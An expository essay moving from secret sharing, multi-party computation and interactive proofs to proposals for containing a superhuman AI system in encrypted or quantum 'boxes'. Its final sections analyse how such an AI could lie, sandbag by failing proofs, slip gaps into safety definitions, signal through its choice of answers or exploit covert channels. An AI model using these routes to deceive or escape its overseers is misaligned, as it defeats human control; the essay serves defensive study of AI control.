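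In general, the forged tag must be t + a(m′ − m). If p is prime and the new message m′ differs from m, every value of that tag is equally likely. With p near 2¹²⁸, one attempt succeeds with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. No other scheme with a 256-bit key can do better, because Maurer's bound for that key length is 2⁻¹²⁸. The receiver should still limit the number of attempts, since a million guesses are a million times as likely to succeed.

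Two messages tagged with the same a and b would give the attacker two equations in two unknowns, enough to work out both. But the parties only have to replace b. It acts as a one-time pad on the product am, so the tag reveals nothing about a, which they can keep. Long messages are not much harder. The sender cuts the message into blocks m₁ to m_k and uses

t = m₁a + m₂a² + … + m_k aᵏ + b mod p.

A forgery now works only if a is a solution of an equation of degree k, which has at most k solutions, so the chance is at most k/p. For a million blocks and p near 2¹²⁸, that bound is about 3 × 10⁻³³. With this approach, the parties don't have to put the whole message through a cryptographic transformation, as *Bucket Hashing and its Application to Fast Message Authentication* points out. Everyday software often gets b from a cipher such as AES, which uses less key but makes the security depend again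 on limits to the adversary's computing power.

An attacker can still block or delay a tagged message. Because both parties hold the same key, a third person cannot tell from the tag which of them wrote the message.

### Splitting a secret among several people

The keys for pads and tags must be stored, and encrypting them only creates another key to protect. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, observed that one accident can destroy a single well-guarded copy, while extra copies give a thief more places to try.

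Shamir started from a textbook puzzle about 11 scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary locks, each of the 462 possible groups of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. Each scientist must therefore carry 252 keys, one for each group that excludes them. Shamir's method replaces the locks and keys with one number per person.

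Suppose a dealer wants to share the secret 5 among three people so that any two can recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line 5 + 3x, again taking remainders after dividing by 11. The three shares are the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 and 3. Any two shares are enough because two points determine a line. For example, holders 1 and 2 subtract 8 from 0 to get −8, which is the same as 3 mod 11, so they know the slope. They then subtract 3 from 8 to get the line's value at x = 0, which is the secret 5.

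Holder 1 alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 8 mod 11. Every secret from 0 to 10 is still possible, each with exactly one slope:

| Secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The dealer chose the slope uniformly at random, so holder 1's share gives no reason to prefer any of the 11 secrets. This is true only if the slope can be 0, even though all three shares then equal the secret. If the dealer excluded 0, holder 1, whose share is 8, could rule out 8 as the secret.

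To require k people instead of two, the dealer uses a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at 0 is the secret. Any k points determine the polynomial. Exactly one polynomial also fits any k − 1 points together with any guess at the secret, so the proof works as in the table. The other shares must stay completely hidden, because even a few leaked bits can matter. With n = 2k − 1 shares, the owners can recover the secret after losing k − 1 of them, and a thief who steals k − 1 of the rest learns nothing. The dealer can also give important people more shares. In Shamir's example, a company's cheques need three shares, and the president holds three, each vice-president two and every other executive one. The president can then sign alone, and a vice-president needs one colleague.

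In this company, executives insert cards holding their shares into a signing device, which rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. Shamir notes that a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices to forge a signature. But the device briefly holds the whole key, so an attacker who controls it at that moment needs no accomplices.

### Dealers and shareholders who cheat

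Shamir's scheme also relies on everyone being honest about the numbers. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, explained what can go wrong otherwise. If holder 3 in the example reports 4 instead of 3, holders 1 and 3 recover 10 instead of the real secret, 5. When all three compare shares, they can see that the points are not on one line, but not which point is wrong. A dishonest dealer can do more damage. If the dealer hands out 8, 0 and 4, holders 1 and 2 recover 5, holders 1 and 3 recover 10, and holders 2 and 3 recover 3. The holders may discover this only years later, when they need the secret.

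Chor, Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Achieving Simultaneity in the Presence of Faults*, introduced sharing schemes in which the holders can check their shares without learning the secret. In Feldman's version, a dealer who uses the line s + ax also publishes A = gˢ and B = gᵃ. These are powers of a public number g in a kind of arithmetic where powers are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse. Holder i, with share yᵢ, checks that

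g^(yᵢ) = A × Bⁱ.

No dealer, however powerful, can get a wrong share past this check. But anyone who can reverse the powers, which is called computing discrete logarithms, can recover s from A. The secrecy is now computational, meaning that it holds only against adversaries who can't do this calculation.

In Pedersen's scheme (*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, 1992), the dealer publishes gˢhʳ, where s is the secret, g and h are public numbers, and r is random. For every possible s, exactly one r gives the published value, so the value reveals nothing about s, even to an adversary with unlimited computing power. However, a dealer who can compute discrete logarithms can hand out inconsistent shares.

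Pedersen also proved that no scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can give both guarantees. If even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not produce inconsistent shares, then k − 1 dishonest holders with the same power could try every possible value for one more share until one passed the public check. That share would have to be consistent with their own, so together the shares would give them the secret.

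Pedersen's scheme looks like the better choice if mathematical advances eventually make discrete logarithms easy to compute. To cheat, a dealer has to compute the discrete logarithm before sending the last share. Later progress might let a holder present a false share, but it could not expose the secret. With Feldman's scheme, the same progress could let someone who recorded the dealer's published numbers extract the secret decades later.

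Both guarantees are possible if the holders can also talk to one another and enough of them are honest. Rabin and Ben-Or's *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* uses a check much like the tag am + b. The dealer gives Alice her share s and a random number y, and gives Bob a random nonzero number b and c = s + by mod p. When Alice later shows Bob s and y, he checks that s + by mod p equals c. Until then, b and c reveal nothing about s, because every possible s fits with some y. To pass off a different share, Alice has to guess b, and she succeeds with probability 1/(p − 1).

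A dishonest dealer might give Bob numbers that don't match, so that he rejects Alice's genuine share. The dealer therefore has to supply many sets of numbers, and Alice asks Bob to reveal a random half. With 40 sets, the dealer can fool her only by guessing exactly which 20 she will pick, a chance of about 1 in 138 billion.

### Renewing shares

If a secret has to last for many years, an attacker can collect shares slowly. In *Proactive Secret Sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues had the holders replace their shares at regular intervals without changing the secret. If the secret must last five years, weekly renewal leaves an attacker one week to collect enough shares instead of five years.

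The holders renew their shares by adding a random line that passes through zero. Adding 6x to 5 + 3x gives 5 + 9x, so the shares change from 8, 0 and 3 to 3, 1 and 10, and the secret is still 5. A thief who copied holder 1's old share, 8, and later holder 2's new share, 1, would draw a line through them and get 4, which is wrong. Since the thief doesn't know how much the slope changed, the two shares reveal nothing about the secret. In the actual protocol every holder contributes a random polynomial, so the holders don't have to trust anyone to choose the change.

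An attacker may eventually break into every holder's computer this way and still not get the secret, as long as it never controls enough of them in any one period. Alon, Galil and Yung (1995) designed the scheme in *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary* for the same kind of attacker. But the holders must actually erase their old shares. They must also be able to remove an intruder, which Herzberg and colleagues assume a reboot with clean software will do. An intruder present during an update counts as present in both the old and new periods.

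Renewal also needs fresh random numbers. Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues note in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited* that the original 1991 model of such attacks, by Ostrovsky and Yung, assumes the attacker cannot predict or reconstruct the random numbers a computer uses after it is cleaned. Cleaning the computer will not be enough if it gets those numbers from a formula whose starting value the intruder copied.

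Herzberg and colleagues prove that their basic renewal step is information-theoretically secure if the holders follow the rules and exchange the random changes with perfect secrecy. Their full system, however, sends these changes by public-key encryption and assumes an attacker of limited computing power. Someone who recorded the messages and broke the encryption years later could work out how the shares had changed and then combine shares stolen in different weeks. To keep information-theoretic security, the holders would also need one-time pads for the changes they send.

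### Computing with secrets that nobody sees

Shamir's signing device had to rebuild the key to use it. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties jointly compute a result without revealing their inputs to one another, so they can use a secret split among them without reassembling it.

Adding two shared secrets is easy. Suppose the three holders also have shares 6, 8 and 10 of the secret 4, from the line 4 + 2x. Each adds their two shares, which gives 3, 8 and 2 mod 11. These are points on the line 9 + 5x, so the holders now have shares of the sum, 9, although none of them knows 5, 4 or 9.

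Multiplication is harder. The products of the shares are 4, 0 and 8, which are points on the curve 9 + 6x². Its value at 0 is 9, the remainder of 5 × 4 = 20. But the product of two lines is a quadratic curve, so recovering the result takes three people instead of two, and another multiplication would raise the number further. The coefficients are also no longer completely random, which could leak information. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) solved both problems. After each multiplication, the participants add random polynomials whose value at 0 is zero, then jointly convert their shares into shares of a polynomial of the original degree with the same value at 0. Any computation can be broken into additions and multiplications, so the method works for every function.

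The number of corrupt parties it can tolerate depends on what they do:

| Corrupt parties | Broadcast channel | Number tolerated | With 10 parties | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules but pool what they see | Not needed | Fewer than n/2 | 4 | None |
| Do anything they like | Not needed | Fewer than n/3 | 3 | None |
| Do anything they like | Needed | Fewer than n/2 | 4 | Tiny, but not zero |

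Ben-Or and colleagues proved the two results without a broadcast channel and showed that neither limit can be raised. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently reached the n/3 limit at the same time in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*, using a different method that has a tiny chance of error. Rabin and Ben-Or proved the last result a year later.

A two-person example shows why merely curious parties must be a minority. Suppose Ann and Ben each hold a bit and want to know only whether at least one of the bits is 1. If both are 1, Ben must not be able to tell whether Ann's bit is 0 or 1, so the messages they exchanged must also be possible if only hers is 0. The same holds if only Ben's is 0. Each of them could therefore have sent their half of the conversation while holding a 0, so the same conversation could occur when both bits are 0 and give them the wrong answer. The argument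 also applies to a larger group split into two halves that each pool their information.

If parties may also lie, the others have to recover the right polynomial from shares that include up to t false ones. Suppose two different polynomials of degree t each matched all but t of the n shares. They would have the same value in at least n − 2t places. But different polynomials of degree t have the same value in at most t places, so n could be at most 3t. With more than 3t parties, only the true polynomial matches all but t of the shares. When a third or more of the parties are corrupt and there is no broadcast channel, the honest ones may be unable to agree on what another party said.

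A broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message, solves the problem of agreement. Rabin and Ben-Or's checks then let the honest parties recognise and reject false shares, so they need only be a majority. A small chance of error remains because a corrupt party could guess the check numbers. Rabin and Ben-Or proved that no method can eliminate this chance once a third or more of the parties may be corrupt.

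Two of these results had gaps that later papers filled. In *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*, Asharov and Lindell (2011) report that nobody had published a complete proof of the result by Ben-Or and colleagues in the 23 years since it appeared. Their own proof needed a new step that seems necessary when between a quarter and a third of the parties are corrupt. In *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority*, Cramer, Damgård and colleagues (1998) found and repaired a flaw in Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol. One part of it had been believed secure against an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running, but it was not. The bounds survived in both cases, but an attacker much better than we are at finding gaps in proofs might have found these first.

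Even a correct protocol can't hide what its result reveals. If three people compute the total of their salaries, any two of them can work together to subtract their own salaries from the total and learn the third. The protocol also can't stop someone from entering a false salary.

### What the theorems take for granted

Each proof begins from conditions that the users have to bring about themselves:

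| Tool | Randomness | Channels and delivery | Erasure | Limit on collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | Random key with as much uncertainty as the message, used once | Key reaches both parties unseen | Both destroy used key | Neither party gives up the key |
| One-time tag | Random a and b, with a new b each time | Key reaches both parties unseen and unaltered | None, if the key stays secret and nobody accepts a used b again | Neither party gives up the key |
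| Shamir's sharing | Random coefficients | Each share reaches its holder in private | Dealer and signing device destroy the secret | Fewer than k shares exposed, and an honest dealer |
| Verifiable sharing among holders who can talk | Random polynomials and checks | Private channels between all pairs, plus broadcast above the n/3 limit | Dealer destroys the secret | Fewer than n/3 or n/2 corrupt |
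| Renewed shares | Fresh numbers the attacker cannot predict | Private channels for every update | Holders destroy old shares | Too few corrupt in any one period, and removable intruders |
| Multi-party computation | Private random numbers for each party | Private, authenticated channels and messages on time, plus broadcast above the n/3 limit | None, if the limit on collusion holds for as long as the inputs matter | Fewer than n/3 or n/2 corrupt |

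A weakness in the randomness reduces the guarantee by an amount we can calculate. If a program produces a million-bit pad from a 40-bit starting value, the pad has at most 40 bits of entropy, though it may look random and its users would notice nothing wrong. An attacker who knows the program can try all the starting values, about a trillion, and for most messages only one will give readable text.

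Private channels are hard to provide, though a theorem can simply assume them. In Shannon's model, the key travels by a means the enemy supposedly cannot intercept, "for example by messenger". Chaum and colleagues suggest that participants could write messages on paper and hand them over. If ten parties use one-time pads instead, they need a separate pad for each of their 45 pairs. They could use ordinary encryption, but Chaum and colleagues note that a protocol is only as strong as its channels. If someone breaks the channels' secrecy, the inputs are no longer safe, although the participants still get the correct result.

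The multi-party protocols also assume that messages between honest participants arrive before known deadlines. If an attacker can delay these messages, honest participants look as if they have stopped cooperating, and they may use up the failures the protocol can tolerate.

Erasure is hard to verify, because someone who says they have destroyed a key cannot prove that no copy remains. If a used pad is not destroyed, anyone who obtains it can read any recorded message it encrypted. Physically destroying the key in front of witnesses helps, provided the key was never stored anywhere else.

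A superhuman attacker would probably do the most harm by breaking the limit on collusion. The theorems depend on how many parties are corrupt, not on whether bribery, persuasion or a software flaw corrupted them. As with the bank's two officers, adding parties helps only if they fail independently, and a flaw in software they all run could corrupt them all at once. The guarantee therefore depends as much on using different software and people who don't report to the same manager as on the number of shares.

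### Secrets, joint decisions and unsafe advice

These tools protect secrets and joint decisions, but none of them makes a system's output safe to act on. Suppose an AI system designs a drug for a company. The company can use a pad to keep the design from its competitors, and the laboratory can use a tag to check that nobody altered it in transit. The company can also split the key that authorises production among five directors, so that no two of them can start production on their own. If the drug is poisonous, the tag will still be valid, and directors who cannot recognise the danger may all approve it.

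Multi-party computation doesn't help with this either. It guarantees that the parties correctly compute the function they agreed on from whatever inputs they entered. If the AI system is one of the parties, it may lie about its input, and if it wrote the function, the function may be the wrong one. The company needs some way to check the design, even though the system that produced it understands the subject far better than the people checking it.

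## How a weak checker can rely on a stronger prover

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how someone with an ordinary computer can check claims from a source that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. In an interactive proof, the checker questions this source, called the prover, about a precise claim and then accepts or rejects the claim. The proof must have completeness, which means that an honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim. It must also have soundness, which means that the checker accepts a false claim with at most a stated small probability, whatever the prover does. Against a superhuman liar, the checker relies on soundness because it covers every strategy, including those no human would think of.

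### Telling two networks apart

A standard example concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the right renumbering. It is much harder to show that no renumbering works, since 50 points have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of them. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson described an interactive proof of this in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991), when nobody knew of an efficient written one. Each round has four steps:

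1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker renumbers the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The checker rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

Suppose one graph is a chain of four points and the other is a star, with one point joined to the other three. A renumbered chain is still a chain, so an honest prover always answers correctly. Telling larger graphs apart may take an enormous amount of work, but only the prover has to do it.

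Now suppose the prover is lying and both graphs are chains, 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3. There are 12 different ways to number a chain, and randomly renumbering either graph produces each of them with probability 1/12. The graph the prover receives is therefore equally likely after heads or tails, just as a one-time pad's ciphertext is equally likely for every message, so the prover can only guess and passes the round with probability 1/2. It passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, and 40 rounds with probability about one in a trillion.

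This works only if the coin tosses stay secret, because a prover that can see or predict them passes every round. As with the one-time pad, the random choices must not come from a short starting value, such as one of 40 bits. For graphs of 50 points, one message is almost certainly enough for the prover to identify that value, and it then knows every toss in advance.

### Claims about more cases than anyone could examine

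Interactive proofs work for more than graph comparison. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that a checker can verify by interactive proof, in polynomial time, exactly those claims that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. Results from 1987 had suggested that interactive proofs might be little more powerful than written ones, according to a timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, from a university course. Shamir's result was the last of three breakthroughs between 27 November and 26 December 1989 that showed otherwise.

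A circuit with 100 input bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and a computer could test them one after another, reusing the same memory each time. A prover can therefore convince the checker that the circuit gives the right output for all of them. A prover can also convince the checker that the first player can force a win in a game of 100 moves with two options at each move.

The main technique turns a claim about all the cases into a claim about one random point. Take two switches, x and y, each 0 or 1, and the formula

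f(x, y) = x + y − xy,

which is 1 if at least one switch is on. It is 1 in three of the four settings, but a dishonest prover claims that it is 1 in all four. All the arithmetic uses remainders after dividing by 101.

The checker first asks for the total over both values of y, as a function of x. The true function is 1 + x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it has to send something else, say 1 + 2x. The checker then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and substitutes it for x, even though a switch can only be 0 or 1. The prover's function gives 15 and the true one gives 8, so the prover now has to defend another false claim, with one fewer switch. It sends a function of y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15, say 14 − 13y. The checker picks another random number, say 3, at which this function equals 76. The checker then works out directly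 that f(7, 3) is 90, so it rejects the claim.

If the prover's line is false, it can cross the true one only once, so in each round a false claim becomes a true one with probability at most 1/101. With n switches, a prime p instead of 101, and a formula of degree at most d in each switch, a lying prover succeeds with probability at most nd/p. For 100 switches, d = 10 and p near 2¹²⁸, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. The checker asks 100 questions instead of going through all of the roughly 10³⁰ settings.

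The prover must answer before it sees the checker's next random number. If it had known that 7 was coming, it could have sent 87 + 32x. The values of this function at 0 and 1 add up to 4, which matches the lie, and its value at 7 is 8, which is correct. The prover could then have told the truth from that point on and passed. The checker doesn't have to keep a random number secret after using it, unlike the coin in the graph example, which had to stay hidden because the prover's task was to guess it. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026) states the theorem in a form where the checker sends only random strings.

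Games need a little more, because they involve claims that for every move by one player there is a good reply by the other. *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (Liu, 2026) uses a version in which multiplication stands for "for every" and x + y − xy stands for "there is". Repeated multiplication could make the functions far too long to send, so extra steps devised by Shen keep their degree at two or less. A lying prover's chance of going undetected over all the rounds is below 1/4, and repeating the protocol 20 times reduces it to about one in a trillion.

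### What the prover has to be able to do

Soundness holds even against an all-powerful prover, but an honest prover may need that much power to prove a true claim. Proving a claim about 10³⁰ settings can require going through them all, which may be infeasible even for a superhuman system. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed proofs for feasible computations. A server runs the computation and proves the result correct, and the client checks the proof in time nearly proportional to the size of the input. This would suit an AI system that has done a long calculation for someone with a much smaller computer.

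Nobody has found an equivalent method for quantum computations that gives an ordinary checker unconditional soundness and requires the honest prover to have only a quantum computer. Tal (2026), in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, showed that any such method must use the inner structure of the computation rather than treat parts of it as black boxes. Tal suggests that this partly explains the lack of progress. Some answers from a quantum computer are still easy to check. For example, the checker can verify the factors of a large number by multiplying them together.

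Liu's own result, from November, is about checkers that have a quantum computer of their own. They can verify the same range of claims as ordinary checkers, and Kitaev and Watrous showed in 2000 that three messages are enough. Liu proved that two are enough, one from the checker and one back from the prover (QIP(2) = PSPACE). Ordinary checkers probably cannot verify the same range with two messages, because a hierarchy of seemingly harder and harder problems would then collapse to its second level.

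Liu used language models at every stage, from exploration to writing. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post on that week's results, writes that the theorem would have been one of the top complexity results of 2025, but that by November such use of AI "didn't even raise an eyebrow". The theorem adds to what a checker can do, unlike the October refutations, which took hardness assumptions away from defenders. But the construction is far from practical. Even to keep a lying prover's chance of success below 3/4, it runs 2,048n⁸ copies of the exchange in parallel, where n is the total length in bits of a certain circuit's input and output. For n = 100, that is about 2 × 10¹⁹ copies.

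### Separation in place of a hard problem

Sometimes the prover also has a secret to protect. A bank customer who types a PIN into a cash machine reveals it to whoever controls the machine. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else, so customers could prove that they know their PIN without disclosing it. Goldreich and colleagues showed that such proofs exist for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, if secure encryption exists.

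*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) removed this assumption by having the checker question two provers who cannot communicate during the questioning. The paper compares them to two suspects in separate rooms, who may have spent a long time preparing a joint alibi but don't know what the interrogator will ask.

One prover commits to a bit, as if sealing it in an envelope, and the other opens the envelope later. Suppose the bit is m, and the provers share a number r chosen at random from 0, 1 and 2. The checker tosses a coin and shows it only to the first prover, who replies with the remainder after dividing r + m by 3 for heads, or 2r + m by 3 for tails. The reply reveals nothing about m, because r is equally likely to be any of the three. To open the envelope, the second prover reveals r.

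If r = 2 and m = 0, the first prover replies 2 for heads or 1 for tails. To pass the bit off as 1, the second prover would have to claim that r was 1 if the coin landed heads, or 0 if it landed tails. The second prover hasn't seen the coin, so it gets this right half the time. If the provers commit to the same bit 20 times, with a fresh r and a fresh toss each time, the chance that it gets all 20 right is again about one in a million.

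If the first prover could tell the second how the coin landed, they could easily cheat. Separating them replaces the earlier hardness assumption, and no mathematical discovery can weaken the separation. It also only has to last until the questioning ends. Ben-Or and colleagues point out that the separation is needed for soundness but not for keeping the secret, so if the provers found a way to talk a year later, their talking would not expose the secret.

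The two provers could even be copies of the same AI system following the same plan. This is a great advantage over the bank's two officers, who were useful only if they judged independently. But the checker has to block every communication channel between the provers, and Lampson doubted that anyone could list all the covert ones.

### A proof timed against the speed of light

No signal travels faster than light, so distance briefly blocks every channel between two provers, including channels nobody has thought of. Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues used this limit in an experiment with two verifiers, each questioning a nearby prover (*Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021).

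The provers wanted to show that they could colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joined two points of the same colour. The team built the graph, which had 588 points and 1,097 lines, so that such a colouring would be very hard to find. In every round, the provers shuffled the colours, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and used a simple form of secret sharing to split each point's colour into two random labels that added up to it modulo 3. Each verifier named a line and asked for either the first or the second labels of the points at its ends.

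In a fifth of the rounds, the verifiers named the same line and asked for different labels, so they could add up the labels and check that the line's two ends had different colours. In the other rounds, they asked for the same labels at a point they had both named and checked that the answers matched. This second test stops the provers from making up colours to suit the line.

If the provers' labels always match but the colouring is false, at least one line has ends of the same colour. In each round, the verifiers run the colour test on that line with probability 1/5 × 1/1,097, or 1 in 5,485. The chance that they never do so in 548,500 rounds is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Alikhani and colleagues give the same bound for all provers who share only a plan and random numbers. Honest provers reveal very little, because a pair of verifiers running the colour test sees two different colours in random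 order, as it already expected.

The team ran the protocol at two distances:

| Distance | Light needs | Questions and answers took | Minimum distance for that speed | Whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 200 ns | At most 192 ns | 57.6 m | About 1 s |
| 390 m | 1.3 µs | 840 ns | About 250 m | About 2 s |

The shorter setup had a margin of only 8 billionths of a second. An optical fibre synchronised its two verifiers, while the longer setup used GPS clocks. All the equipment was off the shelf, and the team thought that faster chips could reduce the distance to about a metre. A cash machine might then have two slots that far apart, and customers would insert a chip into each.

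The verifiers don't need to know where the provers are. If an answer reaches one verifier before news of the other verifier's question could have, the prover must have answered without knowing that question. This requires the verifiers to trust their own clocks and positions. Their questions must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who steals them in advance can coordinate the answers without any faster-than-light communication.

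A later experiment, *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025), gave the provers different jobs. One commits to the colours of all the points, and the other reveals the colours at the ends of a single line. The verifiers check these against the commitment with an equation similar to the one Rabin and Ben-Or used for shares. They also compare the timing of the questions and answers with the time light takes to travel between the provers.

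### Entangled provers

Provers kept far apart can still share quantum entanglement. Measurements on entangled particles can be more strongly correlated than any plan made in advance would allow, although neither prover can use them to send a message.

A well-known game shows that entanglement can help separated provers. Two separated players each receive a random bit and reply with a bit. Their replies must differ if both received 1 and match otherwise. No fixed plan wins in all four cases, because replies that match in the other three cases also match when both players receive 1. Players who share only a plan therefore win at most 75 per cent of the time, but players who share entangled particles can win about 85 per cent. So a bound on cheating proved for provers who share only a plan may be too low for entangled ones.

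The experiment simplified a protocol from *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (Crépeau, Massenet and colleagues, 2019). That protocol uses two provers if they share no entanglement and three if they may. The verifiers pick one of the first two provers at random, and the third has to give the same answers as that prover. This helps because the more strongly a particle is entangled with a second one, the less it can be entangled with a third.

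Alikhani and colleagues think their two-prover version is probably also secure against entangled provers, but nobody has proved it. A three-prover version has a security proof, but for their graph it requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds, which would take over 100,000 years at half a million rounds a second. Another method would make the security proof work by adding nearly 700,000 points to the graph, but the number of rounds it needs is unknown. The experiment's bound of e⁻¹⁰⁰ therefore shouldn't reassure anyone facing a superhuman system that might have good quantum hardware. Better proofs might lower the number of rounds, so progress in mathematics would help the defender in this case.

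### From "safe" to an exact claim

In the definition used by Ben-Or and colleagues, the prover always claims that a given string of symbols belongs to a precisely defined set. Engineers can put some safety questions in this form, such as whether a control circuit with 64 input bits ever opens a valve while a pump is running. A prover could convince them that this doesn't happen for any of the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. The claim "this plan is safe" does not fit this form, because nobody has defined the set of safe plans.

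The drug company could ask for something narrower, such as a proof that its molecule binds to none of 1,000 listed proteins in a particular simulation. Soundness would then stop the AI system from lying about the simulation's results. But the company would still have to judge whether the simulation resembles a human body and whether the list includes the protein that matters.

Letting the AI system write the exact claim to be proved would bring back the original problem. The system might define safety in a way that looks right to everyone but leaves a gap, then give a valid proof that its plan meets that definition. It might also mislead people by choosing which true claims to prove. The people relying on the proof should therefore choose the questions and understand the definitions well enough to notice what is missing.

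One prover also cannot reliably convince a checker of every exact claim about what a program might ever do. No algorithm can settle such claims in general, whereas every problem in PSPACE has an algorithm that decides it, as *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* notes. Limiting the program's memory makes such proofs possible in theory, but the number of rounds in Liu's version grows with the square of the formula's length. A formula describing a machine with a gigabyte of memory would have billions of symbols, which could mean more than 10¹⁸ rounds.

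A failed proof also doesn't show that the claim is false. The prover may lack the computing power to prove a true claim, or it may deliberately withhold the proof. If the company approves only drugs that pass, an AI system can block a good drug by answering one question wrongly, and the checker can't tell whether the error was deliberate.

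## Proposals for containing a superhuman AI system

Since 2010, researchers have combined tools like one-time pads, secret sharing and interactive proofs into complete designs for containing an AI system far more capable than its operators. Some designs isolate the system, while others let it work but check its actions before a machine carries them out. Each design depends heavily on one or two assumptions.

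### Running a system while it is encrypted

In 2010 Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, proposed a cryptographic box. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do any calculation on encrypted data without being able to read the data.

The one-time pad allows a limited amount of calculation on encrypted data. Suppose the secret number is 5 and the key is 4, so the ciphertext is 9, using remainders after dividing by 11. A computer that knows neither the secret nor the key can add 3 to the ciphertext, which gives 1. The owner subtracts the key and gets 8, the correct value of 5 + 3. But multiplying two ciphertexts m₁ + k₁ and m₂ + k₂ produces terms such as m₁k₂, which the owner cannot remove with the keys alone. Newman (2018), in *Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption*, credits Gentry with devising, in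 2009, the first scheme that handles every calculation.

Christiano's box works in four steps:

1. The owners encrypt the AI program and its data with a public key, and keep the secret key well away from the computer.
2. The computer runs the program in encrypted form, which produces an encrypted output.
3. The owners delete the program, run a test on the output while it is still encrypted, and decrypt only the result of the test, a single bit.
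4. If the output passed, they put it to use. If it failed, they decrypt nothing else.

If the encryption scheme is secure, the encrypted program cannot affect the outside world in any way that a feasible computation could detect. Otherwise, someone could run it alongside an encrypted harmless program of the same length, look for the effect, and tell the two encryptions apart, which the scheme is supposed to make infeasible. Like soundness, this argument covers every strategy the program might try. The owners must fix the number of steps in advance, because nobody outside can see whether the program has finished.

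The guarantee is computational, because existing schemes are secure only if certain lattice problems are hard to solve. Anthropic's models attacked problems of this kind in November 2026. Those attacks are still impractical, but a system meant to contain a superhuman mathematician shouldn't rely on a problem being hard just because people haven't solved it yet.

The test is probably the weaker part. Christiano wanted the boxed system to design a friendly AI system and the test to certify it, but conceded that this was probably incredibly difficult. A more modest use is to have the system solve a problem with exactly one correct answer that a computer can check, such as finding the prime factors of a number. If there are several correct answers, the system can influence its owners by choosing between them. For example, if a drug company would accept any of a million molecules, the system can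 convey about 20 bits through its choice. If the task is to prove a theorem, the owners can avoid this by decrypting only the one bit that confirms the proof is valid.

### A box with perfect secrecy

A later plan, from about 2024, would remove the dependence on lattices. It uses the scheme in *Symmetric quantum fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security* (Liang, 2013), which is based on a quantum version of the one-time pad.

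A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be 0, 1 or a combination of the two. The quantum pad uses two random key bits, j and k, for each qubit. If j is 1, the sender swaps the qubit's 0 and 1 parts. If k is 1, the sender reverses the sign of the 1 part. To someone who doesn't know the key, every encrypted qubit looks the same whatever it contained, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing.

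To compute on the encrypted qubits, the machine adjusts each step to suit the key. For example, a rotation by an angle θ about one particular axis stays the same if j is 0 and becomes a rotation by −θ if j is 1. Liang shows that no step needs more than three replacement steps, so the encrypted program is at most three times as large as the original. That is a very small cost compared with ordinary homomorphic encryption, and it made the scheme attractive for a box.

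The machine needs j to rotate the qubit in the right direction. Liang notes that only the owner of the secret key can process the encrypted data correctly, so the computer running the AI system would hold the key that decrypts it. Preparing the adjusted program elsewhere doesn't solve this, because anyone who compares it with the original can see which rotations changed direction and work out bits of the key. The secrecy is perfect against an outsider who has only the ciphertext, but the box was meant to keep the key from the machine.

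*Quantum fully homomorphic encryption scheme based on universal quantum circuit* (Liang, 2014) presents a scheme that is described as perfectly secure and whose computing step doesn't use the encryption key. But such schemes have general limits, and a version with ordinary bits shows why.

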